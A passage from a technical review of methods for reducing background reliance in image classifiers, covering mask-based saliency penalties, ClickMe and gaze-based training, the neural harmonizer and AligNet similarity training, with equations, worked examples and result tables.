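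ActDiff has the highest overlap for hearts, but its AUC is only 0.03 higher than with standard training. For pneumonia, it has the lowest overlap and the highest AUC. Viviano and colleagues found no relationship between overlap and AUC across the runs on either X-ray task.

With GradMask, the network reached an AUC of 0.49 on pneumonia, which is far above 0.20 but no better than guessing. This means that it had largely stopped relying on the reversed cue but had not learned to recognise pneumonia instead.

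The overlap score also depends on the choice of saliency map. For masked training on pneumonia, overlap rose from 0.05 to 0.08 when measured with integrated gradients but fell from 0.08 to 0.04 when measured with occlusion. Scores cannot be compared between tasks because they depend on the size of the marked region. If the region covers a share *m* of the image, a random map scores about *m*/(2 − *m*), which is 0.33 for half the image and 0.05 for a tenth of it.

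### Why better maps and better accuracy can come apart

A simple linear score shows how this can happen. Suppose a network multiplies each pixel *x*<sub>i</sub> by a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> and adds up the results. If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the average difference between two hospitals' images at that pixel, for equally healthy patients, then the choice of hospital changes the score by

$$\text{shift} = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i$$

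A gradient map shows only the size of each *w*<sub>i</sub>, not its sign. Suppose one hospital's images are brighter than another's by 2 units everywhere. A network whose only nonzero weight is 1, on a pixel inside the heart, has a perfect map, but its score shifts by 2 between hospitals. Adding weights of 1.5 and −2.5 on two pixels near the shoulder makes the map much worse but reduces the shift to 2 × (1 + 1.5 − 2.5) = 0.

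In the crosses task, the misleading cue is confined to the box and the crosses contain no information about it, so making the network rely on the crosses instead removes the problem. But a change of X-ray machine or viewing direction can alter the appearance of the whole chest, including the marked region. Shuffling the pixels outside the region also keeps their brightness values, so it doesn't hide a difference in overall brightness.

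Viviano and colleagues suggest that the map may also highlight pixels outside the region because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. A filter learned inside the region can respond to similar shapes outside it, even if the network never learned to use the pixels there as a cue for the disease.

### Doubts about the X-ray comparison

The X-ray results are a weak test of the Ross penalty. The researchers tuned its strength between 0.0001 and 10 and settled on 0.0001 for both tasks, so the penalty probably had little effect.

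It is also unclear how much of ActDiff's gain on pneumonia comes from its penalty. In a wider search, a penalty strength of about 10<sup>−12</sup> gave an AUC of 0.71, slightly better than the original result. Viviano and colleagues suspect that even such a small penalty matters here. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also almost 600 times lower than in standard training and could explain the gain. The network had better accuracy even though its map was worse.

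Most of these methods also needed validation images in which the misleading link was reversed. When the validation images had the same link as the training images, the researchers could not tune the penalties, so they set the strength to 1. On pneumonia, no method then scored above 0.43 on the test set. On hearts, masked training still reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 for standard training.

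The study covers small medical data sets with large, deliberate shifts, and its authors caution against concluding that maps and accuracy are unrelated everywhere.

### Moving a transformer's relevance onto the object

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, obtained better results on ordinary photographs. They fine-tuned ViTs already trained on ImageNet, using only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes.

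Their relevance map multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. It discards negative values, averages over the attention heads and combines the layers. Unlike attention rollout, the map depends on the class. The loss is

$$L = 0.8\,(2L_{\text{bg}} + 0.3L_{\text{fg}}) + 0.2L_{\text{class}}$$

*L*<sub>bg</sub> pushes relevance on the background towards 0, and *L*<sub>fg</sub> pushes relevance on the object towards 1. *L*<sub>fg</sub> has a low weight so that the network can rely mainly on informative parts of the object, such as a face. *L*<sub>class</sub> rewards confidence in the class the network already predicts, which helps preserve its accuracy.

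The table shows accuracy for a medium-sized ViT on ImageNet and on two harder sets, ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs) and ObjectNet (household objects in varied settings).

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 |
| GradMask | 81.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 |
| Ross penalty | 81.9 | 18.9 | 38.1 |
| Relevance maps, human masks | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 |
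| Relevance maps, automatic masks | 80.4 | 23.0 | 40.8 |
| Relevance maps, human masks, no background term | 81.5 | 19.1 | 39.7 |

Across seven ViTs, fine-tuning with human masks raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, and lowered it by 0.8 on ImageNet. Classes left out of the fine-tuning set gained about as much on the harder test sets as the classes in it.

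The maps also improved. For the ViT in the table, their overlap with the true outlines rose 7.5 points, from 58.3% to 65.8%. The two models whose maps improved least also gained least on ImageNet-A. But the model whose maps improved most, by 17.4 points, gained less on ImageNet-A than that ViT.

Lower background reliance probably explains part of the gain. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 points on sketches, which often have plain backgrounds or none, and a DeiT lost almost all of its ImageNet-A gain without the background term. But the ViT in the table kept more than half of its ObjectNet gain without that term. Chefer and colleagues did not test the same objects on different backgrounds, so their results do not measure how much background reliance fell.

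The comparison with the older penalties is also uneven, because the researchers struggled to tune the penalties for transformers, whose input gradients are less stable, and could not run them successfully on every model.

### Letting another model draw the mask

Marking images by hand is slow, so newer methods use vision-language models instead. Yang and colleagues gave one the word "digit" and trained a small CNN to match the maps it produced. The CNN trained only on the maps for the first 11 to 13 passes through the data, then on the labels as well. It reached 96.2% accuracy on Decoy MNIST and 64.9% on ColoredMNIST.

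This still required human knowledge. For Decoy MNIST, Yang and colleagues also told the model to treat "corner patch" as background, so they already knew the cue. For ColoredMNIST, they reduced the target to a thin band around the digit's edge to encourage the CNN to use shape.

The method in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) requires only a short description of each class. It picks the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since shortcuts are easy to learn. It computes a saliency map for each image and uses the map to divide the whole image into clusters. GPT-4o then judges whether each cluster covers something relevant, and the irrelevant clusters become the marked pixels in the Ross penalty.

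The test used knee X-rays in which a hospital tag appeared on 50% of the healthy knees but 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Choosing images the classifier was confident about helped, since 56% of those had a tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 20 points with GPT-5, without a loss in overall accuracy. Training on equal-sized groups raised worst-group accuracy further but lowered overall accuracy.

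The method also improved worst-group accuracy on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured bandages were the misleading cue. Tags and bandages are separate from the knee or lesion, so these tasks are more like the crosses than the chest X-rays. Koebler and colleagues note that location can't always separate relevant features from misleading ones. On the skin photographs, GPT-4o marked areas outside the lesion as irrelevant even when they contained no bandage, so the penalty could also cover cues that nobody had described, such as slight shadows.

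In a user study, 18 participants judged the maps after training to be closer to their expectations in 86% of cases. This agrees with the accuracy results, but the gain in worst-group accuracy is stronger evidence that the classifiers relied less on the cues.

### Large changes in maps, small changes in accuracy

In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how much mask quality matters by comparing detailed object masks with rough regions derived from CLIP. Their method adds *λ*(*β* − *α*) to the usual loss, where *α* is the average Grad-CAM value inside the mask and *β* is the average outside it. They trained six kinds of network on breast ultrasound, pet and flower images.

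Averaged over all 18 combinations, the networks trained with detailed masks had an overlap of 61.1%, compared with 5.4% for those trained with CLIP's regions. Their average accuracy was only 1.2 points higher, at 88.7% compared with 87.5%.

The researchers also blacked out pixels in order of their saliency. Confidence fell faster for the networks trained with detailed masks, so their saliency maps better identified the pixels that affected the answer. The other networks did not necessarily rely on the background, since they may have used the object while their maps highlighted other pixels. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit may be better maps rather than better performance. Their test images came from the same collections as the training images, so a network could still benefit from familiar backgrounds.

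### The same masks without a map penalty

Training with masks gives a network extra information, which might help even without a saliency map. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Not to Learn*.

Their method divides an image into 50 regions and searches for a small set *S* that supports the correct label *y*. It scores each set by

$$F(S) = p(y \mid \text{only } S \text{ visible}) + 1 - p(y \mid S \text{ hidden})$$

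If a region alone gives the label a probability of 0.7, and hiding it lowers the probability to 0.4, its score is 0.7 + (1 − 0.4) = 1.3. When the most important region lies off the object, training pushes its score down. Training also penalises later off-object regions that raise the score of the set. The method applies these penalties only to images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently, so it does not suppress the whole background equally.

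Two control methods use the same masks, but only to edit the training images. One randomly replaces backgrounds with a plain colour, and the other pastes objects onto random backgrounds, as in ImageNet-9's Mixed-Rand. The table shows accuracy on unedited photographs.

| Images and model | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Plain backgrounds (%) | Random backgrounds (%) | Off-object penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
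| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

On Saliency-Bench, editing the images gave about the same gains as the penalty, so most of the improvement comes from the masks themselves. The penalty has a clearer advantage on ImageNet-S, but only for the ViT and the ResNet.

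The same study also tested an older method that penalises saliency outside the mask. With it, the ViT's map pointed at the object in 91% of ImageNet-S images, up from 87%, but the model's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 70.1%.

Chen and colleagues write that better placement of the maps does "not by itself demonstrate reduced causal reliance on background content". They did not measure accuracy after changing the backgrounds of the test images, so the study does not show whether the penalty reduced background reliance.

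### Removing the background before classification

Hiding the background from the classifier gives a stronger guarantee than penalising its use, but the guarantee depends on where in the network the mask is applied. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) points out that a network's deeper layers have already mixed information from the whole image, so a mask applied there can keep only the object's positions and still let background information through. A soft mask, which weakens the background without removing it, leaks even more. The paper therefore selects the object in one stage and removes everything else before the next.

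Unlike a training penalty, this approach needs a mask for every new image, and its accuracy depends on their quality. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tested automatic masks on the background subset of ImageNet-D, a robustness benchmark. Accuracy was 78.5% with masks from a strong segmentation model and at most 71.5% with masks from a model that learns to separate objects without labels.

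## Training on what people click and look at

An object mask treats every part of the object as equally relevant, although some parts may be far more useful for identifying it. Clicks and eye movements can capture those differences. Training on this data, like using mask penalties, pushes the model's saliency map towards a human one.

### The ClickMe game

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected clicks with an online game called ClickMe. The player sees an ImageNet photograph with its label and paints over the parts that matter most for recognising the object. A neural network then classifies the object from the painted parts alone. The round ends when the right label is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds, and faster rounds earn more points. Time ran out in 47% of rounds, but the researchers kept the painted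 areas from those rounds too.

The game had 1,235 players, who produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, an average of about 2.4 per photograph. Players mostly painted the faces of animals, even snakes, and parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits.

Players might have learned which parts help the network rather than which parts help people. To check this, the researchers reused photographs from Clicktionary, an earlier version of the game in which a second person did the guessing. The maps from the two games were strongly correlated.

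The researchers also tested whether the painted parts are enough for people to recognize what a picture shows. They asked 120 participants to decide within 550 milliseconds whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. Participants who saw the parts that ClickMe players had chosen reached their best accuracy with only 6% of the pixels visible. Others saw the parts marked in SALICON, a data set that uses mouse movements to estimate where people look when they have no task. They reached their best accuracy only when the whole picture was visible, so the parts that people look at are not always the parts that identify the object.

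Linsley and colleagues then used the ClickMe maps to train a ResNet-50 with added attention modules, which strengthen or weaken the network's features at each location. Accuracy on new photographs from the game rose from 46.1% to 50.7%. Training on boxes around the objects worked less well, so the detail in the maps was useful. The researchers did not test the network on changed backgrounds.

### More accurate networks agree less with people

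Fel and colleagues used the ClickMe maps to compare 84 networks with people. They computed each network's input gradient and correlated it with the human map of the same photograph. The correlation is 1 if both rank the pixels in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Two randomly chosen halves of the players had an average correlation of 0.66 with each other, so the researchers divided each network's correlation by 0.66:

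$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\rho(\text{network}, \text{people})}{0.66}$$

DenseNet121 had the highest agreement, 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet, reached only 22%, no better than BagNet33, which processes only 33-by-33-pixel patches and has 63% accuracy. The trend remained when the researchers shrank the maps by a factor of 4 or 16, so it does not come only from fine-grained noise in the gradients. The trend also appeared with the Clicktionary maps.

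A control shows that some of these scores mean little. The researchers averaged all the ClickMe maps into one, which is brightest in the middle because ImageNet objects tend to be there, and compared it with the ClickMe map for each photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than this single map did.

Lower agreement with people also doesn't imply greater background reliance. ConvNeXt models had low agreement but the smallest accuracy drops on CounterAnimal's harder backgrounds. A network can use parts of the object that people would not click on, which lowers its agreement without involving the background.

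### The neural harmonizer

To raise agreement, Fel and colleagues developed a training method called the neural harmonizer. It minimises

$$L = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert z(P_i(g))^{+} - z(P_i(\phi))^{+} \big\rVert_2 + L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Here *g* is the network's input gradient for a photograph and *φ* is the human map. *P*<sub>i</sub> produces increasingly blurred and shrunken copies of a map, called an image pyramid. Comparing the maps at every level allows for imprecise clicks, since two marks a few pixels apart overlap once the maps are coarse enough.

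Clicks and gradients have different units, so the function *z* standardises each map by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The + sign then replaces negative values with zero, which limits the comparison to areas of above-average importance. The remaining terms are the usual penalties for wrong labels and large weights. ImageNet photographs without a ClickMe map contribute only to those two terms.

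Because the harmonizer standardises the maps, it rewards gradients that peak in the right place but doesn't require them to be small elsewhere. Suppose a picture has five regions, with the object in the last one. People click only on the object, giving the map (0, 0, 0, 0, 5), while the network's gradients are (2, 2, 2, 2, 7). The averages are 1 and 3, and both standard deviations are 2, so both maps become (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) after standardising and removing negative values. The penalty is zero, although the four background regions together have a larger gradient than the object (8 compared with 7). The Ross penalty would still penalise those background gradients.

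The researchers trained a VGG16, a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet-B0 and a ViT in this way. The ViT's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. The VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly, while the EfficientNet agreed with people much more but gained little accuracy. The researchers checked that the same recipe without human maps gave only the usual accuracy for the VGG16 and ResNet-50, but they do not report this check for the ViT.

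The ViT's agreement is far above what the average map could achieve, so the network did more than learn to favour the centre. But the score uses input gradients, the same kind of map that the harmonizer trains. Measured this way, the harmonized ViT is much more human-like than the ordinary one. When the researchers used attention rollout instead, the improvement disappeared, and the correlation with ClickMe maps was 0.39 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the harmonized one.

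### Effects beyond the trained map

The harmonizer affected more than the gradient map. Fel and colleagues showed people and networks 200 pictures of partly visible animals and vehicles against scrambled backgrounds. They varied how much of each object was visible, starting with the parts that Clicktionary players had chosen. As more became visible, the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary ViT needed to see more of the object. Training did not directly require this similarity, so it is better evidence of changed behaviour than the agreement score. However, the scrambled backgrounds contained no recognisable scene, so the test doesn't measure whether a misleading scene would affect the harmonized ViT less than the ordinary one.

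In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest pixel changes that would alter a network's answer on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They then measured whether those changes lay where ClickMe players had clicked. The correlation was 0.38 for one network with 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet. For the most accurate network, at 89.6%, it was −0.15, meaning the changes tended to avoid the places people clicked.

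The changes matched the clicks better for harmonized networks than for any other network tested. In a picture of a monkey, for example, they distorted the face and left the rest unchanged. For the other networks, including adversarially trained ones, the changes affected the context at least as much as the object.

This is closer to a test of background reliance because the changes alter the network's answer. But the search for these changes follows the network's gradients, which the harmonizer had trained to resemble the click maps. The changes are also tiny, whereas a new background changes hundreds or thousands of pixels by a large amount. A network can be insensitive to faint noise in the grass and still give a different answer when sand replaces the grass.

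Evidence from monkeys suggests that the networks' internal features changed too. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) used the activity of units in 135 networks to predict how strongly neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, responded to different parts of a picture. In highly accurate ordinary networks, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background. Harmonized networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others. However, the neurons also responded to context associated with faces, so a network that resembled them would not ignore context completely. Each of the two monkeys saw only 14 pictures.

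The benefits also carry over only weakly to other human data. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested harmonized models on two outside data sets and found them only slightly more human-like on average than ordinary models.

### Tuning a vision transformer on fixations

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained a ViT to match where people look. The data were 10,000 photographs from SALICON, so they are estimates based on mouse movements rather than recordings of the eyes. Knights turned the estimated fixations for each photograph into a smooth map *H* and compared it with the ViT's attention rollout *R*. The loss was

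$$L = \text{MSE}(c_{\text{tuned}},\, c_{\text{original}}) + \lambda\, D_{KL}(R, H)$$

The first term is the mean squared difference between the class tokens of the ViT being tuned and the original ViT. The second measures how far apart the two maps are. Knights gave both terms equal weight and updated only the attention layers, which hold about a third of the network's parameters.

A control ViT went through the same training with the human maps shuffled, so each photograph was paired with another photograph's map. The control could learn general habits, such as looking near the centre, but not where people look in a particular scene. On 5,000 new photographs, the ViT trained on matching maps agreed with people better than both the control and the original ViT on all five measures.

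Knights also tested for three human tendencies: to look more at people and animals than at other things, to look more at small objects than at large ones, and to concentrate on a few places. The first two rows of the table give differences in attention per unit of area. The last row gives the spread of attention, which would be 15.61 bits if attention were even across the image.

| | People | Original ViT | Shuffled maps | Matching maps |
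|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for people and animals | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Preference for small objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| Spread of attention (bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

Training on matching maps closed about two fifths of the gap between the original ViT and humans for small objects, but only about a seventh for people and animals and a tenth for the spread of attention. For people and animals, shuffled maps produced about half the effect of matching maps, so not all of the effect came from information about where humans look in each scene.

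The ViT's accuracy did not change on ImageNet, on pictures with 15 kinds of severe damage such as fog and compression, or on ObjectNet. Knights calculated that the results on these sets were, respectively, 222, 243 and 89 times as likely under the hypothesis of no difference from the original ViT as under the hypothesis of a difference.

Knights presents this result as human-like attention without hurting performance, but the result also suggests that background reliance hardly changed. The final classifier was frozen and uses only the class token, which the loss kept close to the original. If the first term of the loss reached zero, the tuned ViT would classify the training photographs exactly as the original does, regardless of its attention map. A large fall in background reliance should also have improved accuracy on ObjectNet, where settings vary widely.

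The harmonized ViT shows the reverse pattern. Its accuracy and its performance on partly visible objects changed, but its attention rollout stayed the same. A ViT's attention rollout can therefore become more human-like without a change in accuracy, or stay the same when behaviour changes.

Knights also tried the procedure on a ResNet-50. Because a CNN has no attention weights, Knights used Grad-CAM maps instead of rollout, and trained only the last block of layers. ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation with people fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights suggests that a ViT's separate attention layers make it easier to change where the model attends without damaging what it has learned. But the training failed to improve even the map it targeted, so this particular recipe may have been unsuitable. The harmonizer, by contrast, raised both agreement and accuracy in a ResNet-50.

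### Cropping videos around the gaze

Gaze can also determine which part of each image a network is trained on. In *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning* (2025), Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues used about 3,600 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Only 45 hours had eye-tracking data, so they used a separate model to predict gaze for the rest. They cropped each frame to a square around the gaze point and trained a ResNet-50 on the crops without labels. The network learned to give similar representations to crops from nearby moments and different ones to other crops. For each test, the researchers then kept the network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its features.

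Training on the crops instead of whole frames raised ImageNet accuracy from 49.0% to 50.6%. Accuracy rose more on Core50, from 25.9% to 30.4%. In Core50, the classifier learns objects in seven settings and has to recognise them in five new ones.

The researchers also used ImageNet-9, but removed the object or the background instead of swapping backgrounds. The network trained on crops covering about 39% of the frame lost less accuracy than the one trained on whole frames when the background was removed, and more when the object was removed. This suggests that it relied more on objects. Much smaller crops had the opposite effect, probably because they often cut off part of the object.

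The crops would remove much of the background even if they weren't centred on gaze, so the researchers compared them with crops from the middle of the frame to test whether gaze itself helped. Most averages were less than one point higher with gaze-centred crops, except the average for recognising individual objects, which rose from 62.8% to 67.0%, mainly because of Core50. Gaze may help a network recognise objects in new settings, but without a matching test in familiar settings, the gain could also come from better object features in general.

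*Gaze-Guided Learning* (Li, Xue and Su, 2025) instead gave the classifier gaze as an extra input. Twenty people wearing a virtual-reality headset looked at enlarged versions of all 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A ViT reached 84.2% accuracy with the picture and the gaze path, compared with 81.2% with the picture alone. A ResNet-50 improved from 71.0% to 81.8%.

The aim was to avoid shortcuts, such as associating people with buses, but the experiment did not test for them. The model also needs a person's gaze path for every new picture, and that path may itself reveal something about the label, since people look at horses and ships differently. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model uses the picture differently.

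### Human-like maps without human maps

A network's maps can also resemble human ones without training on clicks or gaze. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four models to write captions and compared their attention with the eye movements of 49 people. Each model combined an image network (a CNN or a ViT) with a text network (a transformer or an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from word to word).

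The LSTM models' attention matched human attention 81% to 89% as well as one person's matched another's, compared with 47% to 74% for the transformer models. But the LSTM models' attention was spread widely over the picture and shifted less than people's did when the task changed. The transformer models' attention was more sharply focused, but on areas that matched human attention less well. Agreement between people was low, with correlations averaging 0.27 and 0.25 for the two tasks, so even 89% of it is a weak match.

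Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, links human-like maps to a limit on how quickly a network's output can change. A 1-Lipschitz network satisfies

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for any two pictures *x* and *x*′, so its output can never change by more than the picture does. This makes the network robust to small changes, and Fel connects that robustness with explanations that match human reasoning. The limit says nothing about objects or backgrounds, however, and adversarial training made ResNets rely more on backgrounds despite their sensible-looking gradients.

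### A background swap after people judged the maps

Nobody appears to have published a background swap on a harmonized network or on a ViT tuned on fixations. The closest test used simpler human data. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, showed people a classifier's Grad-CAM maps and asked whether the highlight was mainly on the object. Two people judged each map, and the researchers used only maps on which they agreed. Training then minimised

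$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \frac{\alpha}{|R|}\sum_{n \in R}\sum_{p} M'_{np}(1 - M_{np}) + \frac{\beta}{|I|}\sum_{n \in I}\sum_{p} M'_{np}M_{np}$$

*M*<sub>np</sub> is the original map's value at pixel *p* of picture *n*, scaled so that the brightest pixel is 1, and *M*′<sub>np</sub> is the value during training. *R* contains the pictures whose maps people approved and *I* those whose maps they rejected. If a pixel originally had a value of 0.9, highlighting it fully adds a penalty of 0.1 in an approved map and 0.9 in a rejected one, before weighting. Training therefore pushes the network to keep the approved maps and move away from the rejected ones, without requiring anyone to draw an outline.

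The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-9. The Ross penalty used accurate object outlines. "Pruning" means the researchers also removed internal features that people judged irrelevant.

| Training | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 91.3 | 78.3 | 13.0 |
| More standard training | 90.7 | 77.9 | 12.9 |
| Ross penalty | 90.8 | 80.1 | 10.7 |
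| Yes-no judgements | 89.4 | 80.9 | 8.5 |
| Yes-no judgements and pruning | 90.1 | 81.7 | 8.4 |

Yes-no judgements on a tenth of the training pictures were enough to cut the gap in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds by about a third. More than half of the reduction came from higher accuracy on random backgrounds, and the rest from lower accuracy on matching ones. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 28.4% to 72.3%. So training a saliency map on human judgements can reduce background reliance, at least in a ResNet-50 that starts with a large gap.

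The effect was much smaller in a better network. Lee and colleagues used the same judgements, made about the ResNet-50's maps, to train ConvNeXt models. Accuracy rose from 87.2% to 89.5% on random backgrounds and almost as much, from 93.1% to 95.1%, on matching ones. The gap fell only from 5.9 to 5.6 points, so most of the improvement came from recognising objects better on both kinds of background.

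## Training on human similarity judgements: AligNet

Similarity judgements show which pictures people consider alike but, unlike clicks and gaze, not which parts of a picture they find important, so training on them can reduce background reliance only indirectly. Muttenthaler and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and several universities, trained networks this way on a large scale using a method called AligNet, published in *Nature* in November 2025.

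### What a single choice implies

When a person picks the odd one out of three pictures, the choice implies that the other two are the most similar pair. Write *s*<sub>ij</sub> for the similarity between a network's representations of pictures *i* and *j*. The network agrees with a person who picks *k* if

$$s_{ij} > s_{ik} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{ij} > s_{jk}$$

In an example from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), the task is to choose the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute the models' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

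For training, researchers turn the three similarities into probabilities:

$$p(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

Suppose a network gives the fox and the starfish a similarity of 2, the fox and the cat 1, and the cat and the starfish 0. It picks the cat as the odd one out with 67% probability, the starfish with 24% and the fox with 9%. The loss for the human answer, the starfish, is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4. Training reduces this loss by moving the fox closer to the cat and away from the starfish.

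A simplified network shows what this does to the background. Let the similarity of two pictures be the sum of two parts: *a* if they show the same kind of animal and −*a* if not, plus *b* if their backgrounds have the same colour and −*b* if not. If the fox and the starfish share a background colour and the cat has a different one, the similarities are

$$s_{\text{fox,cat}} = a - b, \qquad s_{\text{fox,starfish}} = b - a, \qquad s_{\text{cat,starfish}} = -a - b$$

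The human answer requires *a* > *b*, so the kind of animal must count for more than the background. Training can achieve this by raising *a* without reducing *b*. In other triplets, raising *b* also makes the human answer more likely. For example, if two fish in water appear with a dog on a lawn, the fish match in both animal and background. Natural photographs therefore cause the same problem here as in training on labels, because the background often predicts the right answer.

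The main collection of such choices is THINGS, which has 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people about 1,854 photographs. Because the triplets are random, most choices depend on broad distinctions, such as whether something is an animal or a tool. Each kind of object appears in only one photograph, so the data never show the same object on two backgrounds.

### A linear correction

Ordinary training teaches a classifier to separate tabby cats from raccoons, but the loss doesn't require its representations of tabbies to be closer to those of other cats than to those of raccoons. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) tried to address this in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. They left the networks unchanged and learned a matrix *W* and an offset *b* that map each representation *x* to *Wx* + *b*.

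Fitting *W* to the human choices with only a penalty on large values damaged the finer structure. Only 12.2% of ImageNet validation photographs kept the same nearest neighbour, and performance on other tasks fell. The researchers therefore developed the gLocal transform, which minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{odd}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\lVert W - \bar{w} I\rVert^2$$

*L*<sub>odd</sub> is the average odd-one-out loss, and *L*<sub>local</sub> penalises changing which ImageNet photographs lie close together. The last term keeps *W* close to a simple rescaling of the original representation, where *w̄* is the average of the diagonal of *W*. With this transform, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour. Accuracy improved in learning classes from a few examples and in detecting pictures that don't belong to a class.

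A linear transform can do little to stop a later classifier from using the background. Suppose the classifier computes a score with weights *v*:

$$v^{\top}(Wx + b) = (W^{\top}v)^{\top}x + v^{\top}b$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear classifier on the original representation, so the transform adds no information and can only make some classifiers easier to learn. If *W* shrinks the part of the representation that encodes background colour, a classifier needs larger weights to use that colour, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages them. If the background predicts the label in many training pictures, the classifier may still learn those weights.

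### From 1,854 photographs to ten million triplets

Retraining a whole network could change the features themselves, but 1,854 photographs are too few for this. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tried it, accuracy on ImageNet with one example per class almost always fell below that of the original network. AligNet instead uses the human choices to build a teacher model, which labels many more triplets.

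The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large image encoder trained on pictures with text, plus a linear transform like the one from 2023. The researchers fitted the transform to estimates of how people's answers would be split among the three pictures, so that it reflects how close each choice is. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would score 33.3%, and because people disagree with each other, no model can score above about 66.7%.

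The researchers did the next step without human participants. They sorted ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs into clusters using the teacher's representations. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probabilities the teacher assigned to the three possible answers.

Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. With *t* for the teacher's probabilities and *u* for the student's, the loss over *B* triplets is

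$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{3} t_{sk}\log\frac{t_{sk}}{u_{sk}} + \lambda\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

If the teacher gives the starfish, cat and fox probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the student gives them 24%, 67% and 9% as above, this triplet adds about 0.7 to the sum. It adds nothing once the two sets of probabilities are equal. The second term keeps the student's weights *θ* close to their original values *θ*<sub>0</sub>.

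Students trained on random triplets were consistently worse at learning from one example per class than students trained on triplets chosen using clusters. Choosing the triplets using ImageNet's labels instead of clusters made almost no difference.

The student may also learn the teacher's reliance on backgrounds. A SigLIP encoder had a background gap of 11.1 points in the ImageNet-9 comparison described earlier, and fitting SigLIP to THINGS may not remove this reliance. If the teacher represents two ducks as similar partly because both are on water, the loss also rewards the student for reproducing the similarity that comes from the water.

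### Agreement with people, with and without the human data

A student could improve just by learning from a strong teacher. To separate this from the effect of the human data, the researchers repeated the procedure with a SigLIP teacher they had not fitted to human choices. They tested the students on THINGS and on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgements that 473 people made about ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often each network gave the human answer. The "broad" triplets from Levels contain three pictures from clearly different categories.

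| Student | Test | Original (%) | Unaligned teacher (%) | Aligned teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | THINGS | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | THINGS | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP, smaller version | THINGS | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | Levels, broad | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | Levels, broad | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
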